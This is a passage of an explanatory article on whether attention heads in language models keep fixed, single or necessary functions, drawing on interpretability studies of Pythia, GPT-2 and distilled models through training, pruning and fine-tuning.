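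One of these heads was known for helping the model track the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On broad data, it also did two unrelated things. The model splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attended from the second to the first. It also linked the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability".

To check whether these behaviours were separate, Luger and colleagues looked at the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they varied most. The queries, keys and outputs all formed distinct clusters, one for each behaviour. The three behaviours accounted for most of the examples they saw, but the description was incomplete. When they tried different years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit they had not found through the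 examples or the analysis.

A second head had been labelled as selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most contained one. The head seemed to find whatever content the model was about to repeat, including the label in a sentiment task or a speaker in a dialogue. Its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this head has a single, very general function, though they aren't fully convinced. The narrow test had found a real behaviour but made the head's function look much more specific than it was.

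Another head was harder to describe. In 185 test sentences, each claiming that five cities were in the same country when one was not, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city 98% of the time. But many examples from ordinary text did not fit this pattern. In one passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention weight on "a" from 0.87 to 0.08.

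The reason was that an earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and added information about Zambia to the vector for "a". The later head was responding to that information rather than to the word "a" itself. If pruning removed the earlier head, the later one would probably attend elsewhere in this passage.

Luger and colleagues conclude that a head's behaviour on broad data rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. They chose a handful of heads to study rather than sampling at random, so their evidence cannot establish that most heads have several functions. Older results also suggest that some heads have more than one function. Kadem and Zheng cite a 2023 study by Janiak and colleagues in which one head in a four-layer transformer served different functions in different contexts. In 2021, Pande and colleagues found that about 71% of syntactic heads in BERT were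 also local, though their test had no positional baseline.

HeadVis also helps explain how one head can keep several functions separate. A head can write in different directions for different behaviours. A single neuron always writes in the same direction, so later parts of the network need other neurons to distinguish its meanings. Keeping functions separate is easier for the line-width head, whose behaviours involve different tokens, than for a head that is both positional and syntactic, since the previous word and the subject can be the same word.

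### Functions that outlast their heads

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) examined language models from the Pythia family at up to 154 points during training. In Pythia-160m, head 4.6 began to copy names after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main head for continuing sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" lost this behaviour just as another head gained more of it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly stable throughout.

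The method also stayed stable when individual heads changed roles. For the task with Mary and John, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each step in the circuit depended on the expected type of head. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, which chooses the name, and they did not shift dramatically. But the tasks were simple enough for small models to do, and a harder task might allow a model to switch methods.

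In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) describe the closest case to the translation model's syntactic heads. They followed subject–verb agreement during training in Pythia-1b and in ten versions of Pythia-410m with different random seeds. The models had to choose "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Pythia-1b got 99.0% of the sentence pairs right after 2,000 training steps and 94.8% after 143,000. Early on, heads 15.7 and 15.2 carried almost all the information about the subject's number to the verb. By step 18,000, head 13.7 had become the most important and remained so. None of the models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end.

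To measure a head's importance, Yao and colleagues used the average log ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong verb forms. They call it the agreement gap, G, and it was 3.48 in the finished model. Mean-ablating head 13.7 reduced it to 1.15, so the head's "necessity" was

(3.48 − 1.15)/3.48 ≈ 67%

They also replaced the head's output with its output on the matching sentence whose subject had the opposite number. The gap fell to −1.25, which means that the model now preferred the wrong form. Changing the subject itself would have given −3.48, so the head's "sufficiency" was

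(3.48 + 1.25)/(3.48 + 3.48) ≈ 68%

The neurons that processed the subject changed much less than the heads. Of the 21 most important neurons at step 18,000, 18 were still in the corresponding group at the end. As the main head changed, neurons that had supplied information to the old head began to supply it to the new one. So, without any pruning, a syntactic function moved from some heads to another while the model kept its ability and much of the surrounding circuit.

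He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, show that the number of heads can also vary between training runs. They took ten runs of Pythia-160m that differed only in random seed, all of which got 91% to 99% of the two-name sentences right. For each run, they looked for the smallest set of heads whose outputs, copied from a sentence with a different answer, made the model give that answer on more than 90% of prompts. One head was enough in two runs, two heads in four runs and three heads in three runs. In the tenth run, the smallest set they found had five heads.

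They also followed one run through training. From step 20,000, its accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%. But the share of prompts on which the best single head could determine the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest set of heads they found grew from one to five.

A head can stop meeting the criterion for a function and still contribute to the same task. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked induction heads during the training of three models with about a billion active parameters each. The heads that first met the criterion for induction and those that met it at the end of training overlapped by only about a third. Some early induction heads turned into attention sinks, and switching these off no longer affected the task. In OLMoE, however, head 6.1 went from attending to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token to attending to the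 earlier occurrence itself. Its induction score fell from 156 to 1, but switching it off still lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, much more than switching off random heads in the same layer.

That loss is large because accuracy on this artificial test started at only about 4% to 5%. According to Xu, the head had switched to another role in the same circuit, since finding the earlier occurrence is itself a step in induction. Heads changed in this way in only one of the three models.

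### How interchangeable are heads?

Heads are not fully interchangeable. Head 4.4 in Pythia 1B was a strong induction head from early in training to the end. Attention sinks were even more stable. In Xu's three models, every head that became one remained one at all later checkpoints. According to *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), many heads that eventually represent the task shown in a prompt start out as induction heads, but no head in the models studied changed in the opposite direction. If heads were interchangeable, one would expect changes in both directions.

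Some heads also recur when researchers train the same kind of model again. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained copies of small language models from different random seeds and matched each head in one copy with the most similar head in the same layer of another (*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*). In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of attention patterns was 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. The residual stream differed less between copies than the heads did, which fits the idea that networks can reach similar internal states through different heads.

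Positional heads may be among the more predictable attention heads. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), heads that attend to the previous token appeared at roughly the same stage of training in every copy of Pythia-14M. This shows that training reliably produces such heads, but it doesn't show whether a given head keeps that function or has others.

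A change in attention alone is not evidence that a function has moved, as the models trained on brackets showed. The studies by Yao and colleagues and by He and colleagues are stronger evidence because the researchers changed heads' outputs and measured the effect on the model's answers.

### Fixed, specialised and necessary

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three properties as one. A head's function is fixed if it stays the same over time. A head is specialised if it has only one function, and necessary for a task if nothing else in the network can substitute for it. Yao and colleagues use "necessity" in a weaker sense, because they measure the immediate loss after an ablation and not whether training could produce a substitute.

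| Head | Fixed? | Specialised? | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention sinks in Xu's models | Yes, once formed | Apparently | Not for induction, where tested |
| Line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 | Not tested | No, at least three behaviours | Not tested |
| Name movers in GPT-2 small | Not tested | Unclear outside the name task | No, backup heads compensate |
| Head 4.6 in Pythia-160m | No, it stopped copying names | Unclear | Not permanently, since the model kept the ability |
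| Head 13.7 in Pythia-1b | No, it became important during training | Unclear | Largely, in the finished model |

The table has gaps because researchers who study a head on broad data tend to look at one finished model, while those who follow heads through training tend to use a few narrow tasks. A head that seems to change function in a training study might have had both functions all along, with the task detecting only one of them.

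*Time Course MechInterp* (2025) reports that heads often switch between inactive, specialised and more general roles during training. A head could therefore be specialised at every checkpoint but change function between them. A head could also keep the same three functions throughout training, which would make it fixed but not specialised.

### What each view predicts about pruning

If each head has one function, surviving heads should keep their functions after pruning. A function should disappear when the last head performing it is removed, unless another part of the network replaces it. If heads have several functions, pruning should tend to keep heads that are useful in more than one way, and the network may rely more on a surviving head for something it could already do. If functions belong to the network as a whole rather than to particular heads, further training should preserve the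 useful ones but may move them to different heads in different runs.

| View | What a surviving head should do | Likely reason for a second label after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| One function per head | Keep that function | A small shift across the threshold |
| Several functions per head | Keep its functions, perhaps in different proportions | The head already had both |
| Functions belong to the network | Take on work that the smaller network needs | The function moved to this head |

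If the positional heads really learned to track syntax, the 2019 observation would be the most direct evidence against fixed functions. It would not show that heads are usually unspecialised, because those heads might have had a single function before pruning. If they had both functions from the start, their functions could be fixed, but the heads were never specialised. The small loss in translation quality shows only that most of the pruned heads were unnecessary once the encoder could adapt.

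The training studies show functions moving between heads, including one function that depends on grammar, so real drift is more plausible. But heads in the Pythia models changed functions without any pruning, which weakens the case that pruning causes the drift. It is hard to guess how far this applies to the translation encoder, because the Pythia models were still in their main training, on hundreds of billions of tokens.

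If functions belong to the network, the heads that acquire syntax should also vary between pruning runs. Positional heads would be no more likely than other heads to acquire it, and Voita and colleagues' example would be one of several possible outcomes. If the same positional heads gained the same relations in every run from the same full model, that would suggest something about those heads made them suitable, such as a second function too weak to pass the original threshold.

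Neither of these views implies that any head can immediately take over any function. When Faumi and Sumanathilaka pruned the name movers and their backups from GPT-2 without retraining, the remaining heads did not take over the task. A head may be able to take over another head's function only with further training.

### When to check a label again

A label for what an attention head does applies to a particular version of a model, so anyone who prunes, distils or fine-tunes the model should check the label again before relying on it.

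A function may not stay in the same head when a model is distilled into a smaller one. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compares GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, which has half as many layers. The circuit for choosing between two names collapsed in the smaller model. On a task that involves completing a later year, head 4.1 in DistilGPT-2 had an attention pattern very similar to that of head 9.1 in GPT-2 (correlation 0.945). DistilGPT-2 has no layer 9, so the function could not have stayed in the same position. In *Distilled Circuits* (2025), a distilled model that continued number sequences relied more heavily on its main heads than the original model did, so a head can become more necessary even when its function survives.

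Fine-tuning does not always change what heads do. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on the two-name task made the heads in the original circuit better at what they already did. Training for a broader purpose may have a different effect. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that training language models to reason strengthened specific heads that had not stood out before, so a list of important heads made before such training could be out of date.

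The new check should cover both broad text and the original task. A broad sample can reveal functions that the task misses. HeadVis is one tool for this, and its public version, announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026), covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. An intervention on the original task can then show whether the model still uses the head for that task.

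The label a head receives can also depend on how many prompts are tested. He and colleagues examined claims that a set of heads was large enough to control the model's answers, when the best set actually fell half a percentage point short of the threshold. Estimates from 100 prompts wrongly supported these claims 38% of the time, and estimates from 2,000 prompts did so 16% of the time. If a label is based on a result just above the threshold, a second test can therefore change it even when the head itself is unchanged.
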